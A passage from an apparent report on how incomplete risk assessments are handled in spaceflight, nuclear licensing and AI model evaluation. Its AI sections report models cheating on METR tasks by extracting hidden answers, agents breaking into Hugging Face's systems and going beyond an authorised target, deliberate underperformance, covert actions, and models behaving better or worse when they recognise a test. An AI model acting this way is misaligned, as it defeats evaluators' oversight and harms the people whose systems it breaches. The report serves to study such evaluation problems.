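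Their main evidence is the Space Shuttle, whose estimated risk varied enormously:

| Date of estimate | Basis | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Similar approach, with more use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar PRA, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
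| 2003–2010 | Full-scope PRAs | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Retrospective, for the first flight in 1981 | Full-scope PRA adjusted to the original design | 1 in 12 |

NASA lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, two of the Shuttle's 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 1,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than 1 percent.

The retrospective figure of 1 in 12 is still an estimate by analysts who knew about both accidents. If the risk had stayed at that level, there would have been only about a 12 percent chance that all 24 Shuttle flights before Challenger's last would survive. NASA may have been lucky, or hindsight may have made the early flights look more dangerous than they were.

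Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a detailed PRA would have shown if neither accident had happened. They replaced the probabilities of the two accident causes, debris strikes and solid rocket motor failure, with much lower ones. By this estimate, the actual risk just before the Challenger accident was about five times what a PRA would have predicted, and before the 87th flight it was about three times.

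However, engineers already knew about the hazards that caused both accidents. They knew before Challenger that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. NASA underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had succeeded. The Shuttle is therefore strong evidence that analysts underestimate hazards they know about, but weaker evidence about how much risk comes from hazards missing from their lists.

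Benjamin and colleagues found a similar pattern across 19 families of space launch vehicles, including the Shuttle. Of their early launches, 28 percent failed, compared with 7 percent of all launches. They estimated that total early risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, and three times for the American Atlas. The two were about equal for Delta, because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. NASA can therefore set a larger allowance for a new and complex system built in a hurry than for a modest change to a proven one.

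*A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) expresses the allowance as a completeness factor, the known risk divided by the total risk. It uses an average factor of 0.3, which it describes as roughly consistent with NASA's guidelines for new systems developed under moderate to significant time pressure. If the highest acceptable risk for a first flight were 1 in 100, the risk calculated in the assessment would have to be about 1 in 333 or less.

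Everett and Dezfuli combine the PRA result with what people believed about the total risk beforehand. In their example, people initially expect a 30 percent chance of failure, and the PRA gives 10 percent. With an average completeness factor of 0.3, the combined estimate is 32 percent. This is close to the initial estimate because dividing the PRA result by 0.3 gives 33 percent. A manager who looked only at the PRA might accept a risk that this calculation shows is probably too high. Someone who started with a different belief or completeness factor could reach a different decision from the same PRA.

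### Reactor estimates and the accident record

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the frequency of core melt accidents at American plants at 1 in 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, according to Benjamin and colleagues, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents in which cores melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi. How far this record departs from the estimate depends on what one counts:

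| What to count | Number | Reactor-years | Rate | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times as high |
| Melted reactor cores | 5 | 15,080 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 times as high |
| Accidents up to and including Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times as high |
| Accidents from causes the study covered, according to Benjamin and colleagues | 1 | 15,080 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times as high |

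Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima once, because a single event started it. It makes more sense to count all three melted cores when comparing with a frequency per reactor, since a PRA of each reactor would have included its own core damage. But the three meltdowns are not independent evidence, because the same tsunami caused them.

The early rate in the third row is overstated because the count ends soon after an accident. Benjamin and colleagues nevertheless use that row to argue that the risk when the study was published was four to ten times the study's estimate.

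The comparison also depends on which reactors are included. Rasmussen's team studied American plants, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different design. The accident is weak evidence about whether the team was right about American plants, though it is a reason not to apply their estimate to reactors everywhere. A comparison that excludes Chernobyl would also have to exclude the years that similar reactors ran without melting.

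At the study's rate, one would expect 0.75 accidents in 15,080 reactor-years across all the world's reactors, with about a 4 percent chance of three or more. The three that occurred therefore suggest that the estimate was too low for those reactors as a whole, but they are too few to prove it or to show by how much.

The last row depends on a disputed view of Three Mile Island. Benjamin and colleagues treat the accident as outside the study's scope because the study did not cover how poor instruments could mislead operators. Yet the study had identified small leaks and human error, which both contributed to the accident, as important sources of risk. Three Mile Island is perhaps best described as an underappreciated risk, like the losses of Challenger and Columbia. Benjamin and colleagues concede that some people would also describe Fukushima this way, where TEPCO had left the higher tsunami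 estimates out of its planning.

Part of the difference between the estimate and the record may also come from hazards that analysts can now model. The NRC's study of an American site included fires, winds and earthquakes, and gave a CDF of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 6,700 years of operation, not counting equipment the owner added later. That estimate is close to the historical rate of 1 in 5,000, though it includes no allowance for unknown risks. But an accurate estimate for one plant need not match the average for all the world's reactors.

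### Defence in depth and safety margins

In *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors*, Smith, Youngblood and colleagues (2021) argue that a risk estimate based only on identified accidents is systematically too low. Besides looking at the historical record, they recommend tests that could expose undiscovered weaknesses, monitoring, generous margins and controls that work against large classes of accidents.

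Nuclear regulators mostly follow this second approach and do not multiply the CDF by a factor for unknown risks. The NRC's guide for changes to existing plants treats defence in depth and safety margins as separate requirements that an owner must meet even if the calculated risk is low.

A barrier can protect against an accident even if nobody predicted the cause. Suppose a containment building prevents a large release of radioactive material in nine out of ten core damage accidents, whatever started them. It then reduces the risk of a large release from both listed and unlisted accidents by a factor of ten. The remaining risk is unknown, because nobody knows how often the unlisted accidents happen.

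Several barriers give much less protection if one event can defeat them all. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the builders had not separated the systems' electrical cables. Engineers therefore try to put backup systems in separate places and to use different kinds of equipment.

A safety margin is capacity beyond what the calculations require. If engineers build a pipe to withstand 1.5 times the highest pressure they expect, it can survive pressure 40 percent above that expected maximum, even if they did not foresee the cause. Preparing for twice the highest predicted yield would have just covered Castle Bravo's 15-megaton explosion. But margins protect only against problems that use up the extra capacity, so a stronger pipe will not help if an operator shuts off the water.

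A PRA cannot show how much these precautions help against unlisted accidents, so the NRC has good reason to judge defence in depth separately. But without a number for unlisted risks, it also has no precise way to decide how many barriers are enough.

### The objection that any allowance is arbitrary

Nobody can measure a risk that nobody has identified, so critics can fairly call any particular allowance arbitrary. The estimated factors for launch vehicles range from one to ten, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that other methods gave significantly different early failure rates. An applicant denied a licence because a regulator chose a factor of five instead of three would have reason to complain.

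But leaving out the allowance also requires an assumption. Benjamin and colleagues argue that anyone who compares a PRA result directly with a safety limit is assuming that unknown and underappreciated risks are small compared with the known ones. A decision-maker who accepts a result just below the limit leaves room for almost no additional risk, and has in effect set the allowance to zero. Zero is as arbitrary as any other allowance, and it is less plausible than most for a new and complex system.

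Engineers already apply this reasoning to budgets. NASA programmes routinely keep reserves for costs they can't itemise in advance, and often need more than they set aside. The Hubble Space Telescope, for example, cost more than three times its original estimate after adjusting for inflation.

The reply shows that zero is a poor choice, but not which number would be better. A decision-maker can partly address this by trying a range of factors. If a PRA result is a twentieth of the limit, even a factor of ten leaves the total at half the limit. If the result is half the limit, any factor above two puts the total over it. The choice of factor decides the outcome only for results in between, where more testing or another barrier would be most useful.

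Multiplying every option's risk by the same factor doesn't change their ranking, but using different factors can. In the earlier example, design A had a modelled risk of 2 accidents per million years and design B had 5. If A is as new as Atlas was and B is as well proven as Delta, A's risk is multiplied by three to give 6 and B's by one to give 5, so B becomes the safer choice. An engineer who prefers A would then have to explain why its newness matters less than the factor implies.

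Multiplying has another drawback, even with a well-chosen factor, because lowering the modelled risk also lowers the allowance for unlisted risks. Suppose an owner adds a backup pump, which cuts the modelled risk from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. With a factor of three, the allowance falls from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, although the pump may do nothing to prevent unlisted accidents. Adding a fixed amount, as in the formula of Ord and colleagues, keeps the allowance the same. The owner would then have to justify a smaller allowance with evidence about the unlisted risks themselves, such as new tests or a long period of operation without failures.

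## Whether the assessed system matches the deployed one

A risk assessment covers one version of a system under one set of conditions. Its results may not apply to the system in use if engineers later change the design, as Boeing did when it made a flight-control system on the 737 MAX more powerful. They may also not apply if the test conditions differ from real ones, such as when a pump tested with clean water later has to move water full of debris. Unlike a pump, an AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

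Repeating the test on the final design solves only the first problem. Making a test look real may not be enough either. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a hypothetical model that designs a company's security systems in a test and believes the work is real. The test can still mislead if the developer later uses the model for a different cybersecurity job.

### Assessing a reactor before anyone builds it

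Analysts of an operating nuclear plant can walk through it, interview its staff and use its maintenance records. The designer of a new reactor can do none of this. Drouin and colleagues list what analysts use instead in a design-stage probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and what they then have to assume:

| Missing at the design stage | What analysts use instead | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
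| Inspection of the plant | Drawings, computer models of the layout and normal good practice | Builders will install everything as designed |
| Interviews with plant staff | Interviews with designers and safety analysts | Staff will run the plant as its designers intend |
| A chosen site | Assumed site conditions | The real site will be no worse |
| The plant's own operating records | Data from other plants | Those data fit the new plant, for example because it will have similar maintenance |

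A wrong assumption about layout can greatly change the result. Suppose the drawings put two cooling pumps in separate rooms, and a fire destroys everything in the first room once in 1,000 years. If the second pump fails with probability 0.01, the plant loses both pumps this way 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ times per year. But if the builders run the second pump's power cable through the first room, every such fire disables both pumps, and the frequency is 10⁻³ per year, a hundred times higher. The fire at Browns Ferry did so much damage for the same reason.

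Designers can make the site assumptions safer by using stronger earthquakes and higher floods than they expect at any likely site. The PRA should then overstate those risks at most real sites. But it covers a real site only if that site is no worse than the assumed one in every respect. A site with weak earthquakes but higher floods than assumed would still need a new flood analysis.

Drouin and colleagues advise applicants to record each assumption, explain its basis, and consider a sensitivity analysis for any assumption that matters to the result. Applicants should expect the regulator to hold them to those assumptions as the design develops, and should update the PRA to evaluate any change. This works best when assumptions are specific, because an inspector can check whether two cables run through separate rooms much more easily than whether a layout follows "good practice".

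The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022), a trial-use guide, applies the same approach to reactors not cooled by ordinary water, such as molten salt reactors. Using data from other plants is a bigger concern for these reactors because molten salt pumps have much less operating history than water pumps.

The guide distinguishes a PRA of the plant "as designed, as to be built and as to be operated" from one of the plant as built and operated. Analysts walk through a built plant to confirm that their information matches it. They can't do this before the plant is built, so they should evaluate the available design and operating information and document what they find. Between these two stages, an applicant to build a certified design at a particular site must update the PRA information for that site and for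 any departures from the design. A separate rule requires a fuller PRA before the owner loads fuel.

A plant can also stop matching its assessment after it opens. The NRC points out that the estimated risk may change because of new operating data or better modelling methods, even if nobody alters the plant. It wants owners to monitor for such changes and to consider the cumulative effect of plant changes not yet included in the model.

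### Early versions of AI models

AI developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Evaluators whose tests take weeks may have to start with an early checkpoint, and the developer may then train the model further. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, found jailbreaks in early versions of ChatGPT agent.

Further training can make a model's behaviour better or worse. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI compared the released o3 model with a checkpoint from before its safety training. In a test where instructions pushed the model towards falsifying records, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2 percent at the checkpoint to 0.7 percent at release. In a test for deliberate underperformance, the rate rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Testing only the checkpoint would have greatly overstated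 the released model's rate in the first test and understated it in the second, so no single correction factor would have fixed both results.

Testing every version in full is expensive, so evaluators sometimes argue that a new version differs too little from a tested one to need full testing. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, relied partly on its earlier evaluation of GPT-5, where it had concluded that incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models spreading on their own. METR judged the new model to be such an increment because nothing critical to risk had changed in its architecture, its training incentives or what it could do and access, and its measured performance followed the existing trend.

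This resembles an engineer's argument that a small plant change leaves an existing PRA valid. The argument saves a lot of work, but outside evaluators can make it only if the developer tells them about every important change.

### Testing with and without safeguards

Results from testing a model with and without its safeguards aren't interchangeable. Testing without safeguards shows what the model could do if they failed, or if a thief ran a stolen copy without them, while testing with safeguards shows what an ordinary user can get from it.

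After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, did so 48 percent of the time. The released version should do so less often, because ordinary tasks are usually possible and the safeguards should stop some attempts. If they stopped nine in ten, the rate on equally difficult tasks would be 4.8 percent. But that assumes the safeguards work as well against this model's attempts as they did when OpenAI measured them.

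The opposite mistake is to treat a low score with safeguards as proof that a model lacks a capability, since the safeguards may have lowered the score. OpenAI's quiz of people using ChatGPT agent had this ambiguity. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR avoided it by obtaining both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of the safeguards.

GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its target in OpenAI's test. This is encouraging, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that developers may turn misbehaviour they catch into evaluations, then use those evaluations to improve their models. A perfect score on a test based on one incident is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave in other situations.

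### How elicitation changed a score

A low score may reflect weak elicitation instead of a weak model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, gives an unusually clear example. On the same day in September 2026, its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, published scores for GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its task and controls what it can carry over from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these results:

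| Harness | What the model keeps between steps | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting turned off. That was 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum, so the harness affected its score more than the reasoning setting did. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were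 condensed.

ARC-AGI-3 does not test for a dangerous capability. But if Astra's scores differed as much between harnesses on a test that did, and a company set a capability threshold at 80 percent, Astra would be below the threshold in one harness and above it in the other. The higher score is the relevant one for misuse, because attackers can choose whichever harness works best for them.

The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, but it is a mistake to compare scores across harnesses. The Next Web found that many people, including its own reporters, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent from another harness with Sol's 7.8 percent from the Standard harness. This made Astra look almost 13 times as good as Sol, but its score was eight times Sol's when both used the same harness.

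### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In a test of software tasks, METR could not settle on a score for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR measures a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) reports three estimates from the same data:

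| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success probably overstates how well the model would do at real software work, which seldom has a hidden answer to find. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the resulting confidence interval is the widest of the three, with an upper end almost 900 times its lower end.

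METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested the model was not far beyond its rivals. That seems reasonable, but OpenAI had supplied those benchmark scores and had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, and cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

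### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that it threatens the evaluations that developers' safety frameworks depend on. The problem extends beyond American companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that a group called Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

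OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness can lead a company to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company said that each generation of models is better at recognising tests. A newer model may recognise a test that an earlier one did not, even if testers based it on real conversations.

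OpenAI's evidence came partly from a study in which awareness of being tested seemed to make models look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings in tests and in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the tests, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases.

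The models' success seems to have depended most on what they took the test's purpose to be. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they then treated the warnings as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also found in an experiment that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed the rate substantially. They caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in another model, Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests far more often when it took the user to be testing its ability rather than its limits.

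Other studies found that models looked better when they were aware of being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a statement that the task was part of a behaviour benchmark. The older Fable 5.1's rate changed little, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. A model that responds to an explicit announcement also might not respond the same way to a test it has to recognise for itself.

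In a larger study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used training that cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13.0 to 0.4 percent. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, attributes part of this improvement to the model's greater awareness of being tested. The Decoder reported that removing signs of this awareness from the model's reasoning increased covert actions and adding them reduced covert actions, which suggests that awareness was a cause. However, the share of runs in which o3 mentioned being tested rose only from 2.3 to 4.5 percent, which by itself looks too small to explain a fall of more than 12 percentage points in covert actions.

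That comparison may be inconclusive, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitoring only a model's output will miss such cases. The same uncertainty affects o3's low rate of falsified records. The share of runs in which it reasoned about oversight and grading in that test fell from 54.9 percent at the checkpoint to 2.7 percent at release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for good reasons or had only stopped stating such reasoning.

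Anthropic tries to address this problem by examining a model's internal workings. In November 2026, cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* quoted Anthropic's finding that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32 to 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit results.

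A favourable result can be much less useful if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 7 percent of the runs it believes are tests and in 34 percent of the rest. If it recognises 80 percent of test runs, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 34, or about 12 percent. If it suspects a test in only 10 percent of real use, the rate in deployment is about 31 percent. In the situation Hsu and Arnesen studied, the results would need correcting in the opposite direction, so evaluators can't correct every behavioural test in the same way.

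METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour, because OpenAI had caught and reported it and so would probably catch worse. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. The concern is fair, but it means that neither a good record nor a bad one is conclusive on its own. METR thinks that distinguishing a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers do not normally get before a release.

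### Discounting a negative result

Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because people had instructed it to or by its own choice. Weak elicitation, testing an early checkpoint and deliberate underperformance all make a test less likely to detect a capability the model has.

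Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has some dangerous capability. Their test detects the capability 70 percent of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability, and the test would miss 60 of them. The other 800 would also test negative. A model that tests negative would therefore have a 60 in 860 chance, or about 7 percent, of having the capability.

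If the test detects only 30 percent of capable models, it misses 140 of the 200. The chance after a negative result is then 140 out of 940, or 15 percent. In general, if *p* is the initial probability and *d* is the detection rate,

P(capable | negative) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Detection rate | Chance of the capability after a negative result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 70% | 7% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 30% | 15% |
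| 0% | 20% |

Whether 7 percent is low enough depends on the decision. In the earlier example of precautionary classification, stricter safeguards were worth having if the chance that a model was capable exceeded 1 in 500. To bring a 20 percent chance down to that level, a test would have to detect the capability more than 99 percent of the time.

A second negative result helps only if the second test does not share the first one's weaknesses. With two independent tests that each detect 70 percent of capable models, 18 of the 200 capable models would pass both, and the chance that a model passing both is capable would be 18 out of 818, or about 2 percent. But if both tests use the same poor harness, or the model recognises both as tests, the second may miss exactly the same models, which would leave the chance at 7 percent.

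Evaluators rarely know the detection rate. They could estimate it by giving the test to a model known to have the capability. This would expose a bad harness, but it would not show how well the test works on a newer model that is better at recognising tests. The initial 20 percent is also a judgement. If evaluators had started at 50 percent, a negative result from the better test would have lowered that to 23 percent.

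### What to do about a mismatch

Evaluators can report a range instead of a single score. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 75 to 350 minutes. If a company's limit were ten hours, the whole range would be below it and the uncertainty would not affect the decision. The range for GPT-5.6 Sol, 5 to 40 hours, would include the limit and so would not settle the decision. A statistical range doesn't cover mistakes in how the evaluators ran or scored the test, as METR's three estimates for Sol show.

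Sensitivity cases deal with this better because they show the result under each choice. If the limit were four hours, all three of METR's estimates for Sol would exceed it, so nobody would need to settle how to score cheating. With a limit of 100 hours, the outcome would depend on how cheating was scored. Drouin and colleagues recommend such calculations for the same reason when a reactor designer must make an important assumption about a plant that has not been built yet.

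A safety buffer sets the alarm below the real limit to allow for weak elicitation. Astra's score rose by 37 points with the better harness, so a company with a limit of 80 percent would have needed an alarm at about 43 percent in the Standard harness. But a buffer based on one model may be too small for another, as the tripling of OpenAI's scores in July suggests. A buffer also gives little protection against deliberate underperformance, because a model hiding a capability could score arbitrarily low.

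Retesting the final version is the direct remedy for a changed design, and serves roughly the same purpose as walking through a finished reactor plant. Evaluators still need a good harness, results with and without safeguards, and tests that the model either does not recognise or does not treat differently from real use. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends making test environments more like real use and limiting what models learn about evaluations in training. OpenAI's experience suggests that developers would have to keep renewing such tests as models improve.

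Outsiders can check whether a company's tests are good enough. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (13 November 2026) describes an agreement for Transluce staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well its internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

If these remedies are unavailable or don't work, evaluators can decline to rely on the result, as METR did with its time horizons for Sol. They then need evidence that doesn't depend on the same test. Business Standard reports that Anthropic intends to keep parallel lines of argument for this reason. Discarding a negative result also leaves the initial estimate unchanged. In the example above, the evaluators would still give the model a 20 percent chance of having the capability, and the developer would have to choose safeguards on that basis.

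## Granting permission in stages, or waiting

A regulator or developer with an incomplete assessment can allow part of a project and decide about the rest later. When Ontario Power Generation (OPG) restarts a refurbished reactor at its Darlington plant in Canada, it raises the power in steps. It needs consent from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) to go above 1 percent of full power, and again to go above 35 percent. CNSC's *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 3* (2026) concerns the first of these consents. NEI Magazine describes such a hold point as a checkpoint that the operator may not pass without approval.

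### What makes a stage useful

A stage is useful if a mistake would do limited harm, the stage produces evidence about the next one, and somebody can and will stop the project if that evidence is bad. The restart at Darlington meets all three conditions. At 1 percent of full power, operators have much less heat to remove if the cooling fails. They can check instruments and controls they will rely on at higher power, and the CNSC can withhold its consent.

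Any of these conditions can fail. A small release of an organism that spreads by itself may eventually do as much harm as a large one. A reactor test at low power provides no evidence about whether people nearby could evacuate. A company that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot stop their use later because it cannot recall the copies.

### American construction permits

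Under Part 50 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) rules, a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. TerraPower chose this route for a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. It applied for the construction permit in March 2024, and the NRC issued it to a TerraPower subsidiary on 9 March 2026. Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026) reported the start of construction in April, and Winslow's *Utah, Idaho and Wyoming's governors tour a nuclear power plant under construction* (2026) reported that work was still under way in October.

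The NRC could issue the permit with some safety questions still open. According to NRC's *US SFR Owner, LLC; Kemmerer Power Station, Unit 1; Construction Permit* (2026), the agency found reasonable assurance that the owner would resolve them by the end of construction and that the plant could operate at that site without undue risk. POWER Magazine's *A Historic First* reports that the commissioners stressed they had not approved the design. Before the plant can run, the owner must submit a final safety analysis of the plant as built, and the NRC must judge whether the plant can operate safely. The owner expects to finish building by the end of February 2031.

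The NRC can leave so much unresolved because a reactor without fuel cannot melt down. Until the fuel arrives, a mistake in the assessment puts the owner's money at risk but does not expose the public to radiation. However, construction supplies only some of the missing evidence. It shows whether the builders installed cables and pumps according to the drawings, but not how often a sodium pump will fail in service.

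Under Part 52 of the rules, an applicant can instead settle more issues before construction and receive one combined licence to build and operate. In March 2026, well before Congress's deadline of end-2027, the NRC finalised a third route, Part 53 (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026), which took effect on 29 April. Part 53 is optional and leaves the older routes in place (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). The NRC expects it to let developers complete licensing in stages, according to an announcement on Electric Energy Online (2026). More changes may follow, because in July the NRC proposed a further overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called possibly the most consequential in a generation.

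### Canada's hold points

Canada also licenses construction and operation separately, but the CNSC added hold points within the construction stage at Darlington. In April 2025 it allowed OPG to build one BWRX-300, the small reactor that GE Hitachi also submitted for review in Britain. CNSC's *Decision by the Commission to authorize Ontario Power Generation Inc* (2025) lists three points at which OPG must stop until the CNSC accepts more evidence: before placing the reactor building's foundation, before installing the reactor pressure vessel, and before testing the completed systems without fuel.

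Several groups and individuals told the CNSC that the design was not complete enough for construction to begin. According to the CNSC's *Record of Decision* (2025), OPG replied that the standard plant design was 95 percent complete, and CNSC staff said that regulators typically license construction when a design is about 30 percent complete.

But the percentage does not show how important the unfinished part is. The reactor has two ways of shutting down, one hydraulic and one electric, but both push the same control rods into the core. CNSC staff therefore thought the two were not fully independent, and had not decided whether this was acceptable. OPG had also not convinced them that the main control room did not need to withstand the design earthquake. OPG's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) still needed uncertainty and sensitivity analyses and a calculation of how often small releases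 of radioactive material would occur.

Staff nevertheless thought that the preliminary results left enough margin. OPG estimated that large releases would occur at about 7 percent of the frequency that the CNSC's safety goal allows. The gaps would have to add about 13 times the estimated risk for the total to reach the goal.

The CNSC tied many of the open questions to the first hold point, including the ones about shutdown and the control room, because some answers would be expensive to act on once the foundation and building were in place. OPG could leave its training programme for reactor workers until the third hold point and its start-up procedures until it applied to operate, since changing these would not require rebuilding anything. This is a sensible way to decide what can wait, because a gap should be closed before the step that would make it costly to fix, even if it poses no danger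 until much later.

How well the hold points work also depends on how the CNSC uses them. Its commissioners heard from 85 outside groups and individuals before licensing construction, but they delegated the removal of hold points to one senior official, Ramzi Jammal. Before he can remove one, staff must accept specific documents from OPG for each commitment. On 25 March 2026, OPG formally asked to pass the first hold point, and the CNSC's *Darlington New Nuclear Project* says the CNSC removed it on 30 March. Staff could assess the documents before the formal request, so the technical review need not have fit into those five days. Delegation makes the decision quicker but gives the public less opportunity to challenge it.

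OPG applied for an operating licence in the same month. That decision will require another public hearing.

### Britain's design assessment and the EU's rule for modified organisms

Britain's Generic Design Assessment examines a reactor design before anyone seeks permission to build it at a particular site. Gaps are easier to fix at this stage than during construction, because the designer is still changing drawings. GE Hitachi attached a forward action plan to the unfinished PRA it submitted for the second step. The plan lists where the submission falls short of British expectations and how the company will address this, such as by setting numerical targets for radiation doses and for the risk to individuals and society. The Kemmerer design, already under construction in Wyoming, entered the same process in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower's Natrium reactor begins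 UK GDA process* (2026).

The European Union's Directive 2001/18/EC, on releasing genetically modified organisms, uses stages to control exposure. Under its "step by step" principle, developers should reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, and only if an evaluation of the earlier steps shows that the next one is safe. A crop might go from a greenhouse to a small field trial and then to larger ones before anybody sells it.

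Some effects appear only at a larger scale. Around 2000, researchers in Britain compared genetically modified and conventional crops in dozens of working fields for each crop. The modified crops tolerated a weedkiller. Fields of modified beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and weed seeds, which feed insects and birds, than conventional fields, while fields of modified maize had more. These differences came from how farmers used weedkiller, so a greenhouse test of the plants would have missed them. In 2004 the British government opposed commercial growing of the beet and rape under the methods tested, and accepted the maize in principle.

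These regimes leave different work unfinished at each step:

| Permission or step | What it allows | What may remain unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| US construction permit under Part 50 | Building the plant | Final design details and the safety analysis of the plant as built |
| US operating licence | Loading fuel and running the plant | Updates to the PRA from operating experience |
| Canadian licence to construct | Work up to the first hold point | Severe accident analysis and parts of the PRA |
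| First hold point removed | Foundation and reactor building | Evidence due at the next two hold points |
| Second hold point removed | Installing the reactor vessel | Training programme for reactor workers |
| Third hold point removed | Full tests without fuel | Final safety analysis and start-up procedures |
| Britain's assessment, step 2 | More detailed assessment, but no construction | Full PRA, hazards of the actual site, harm to the public |
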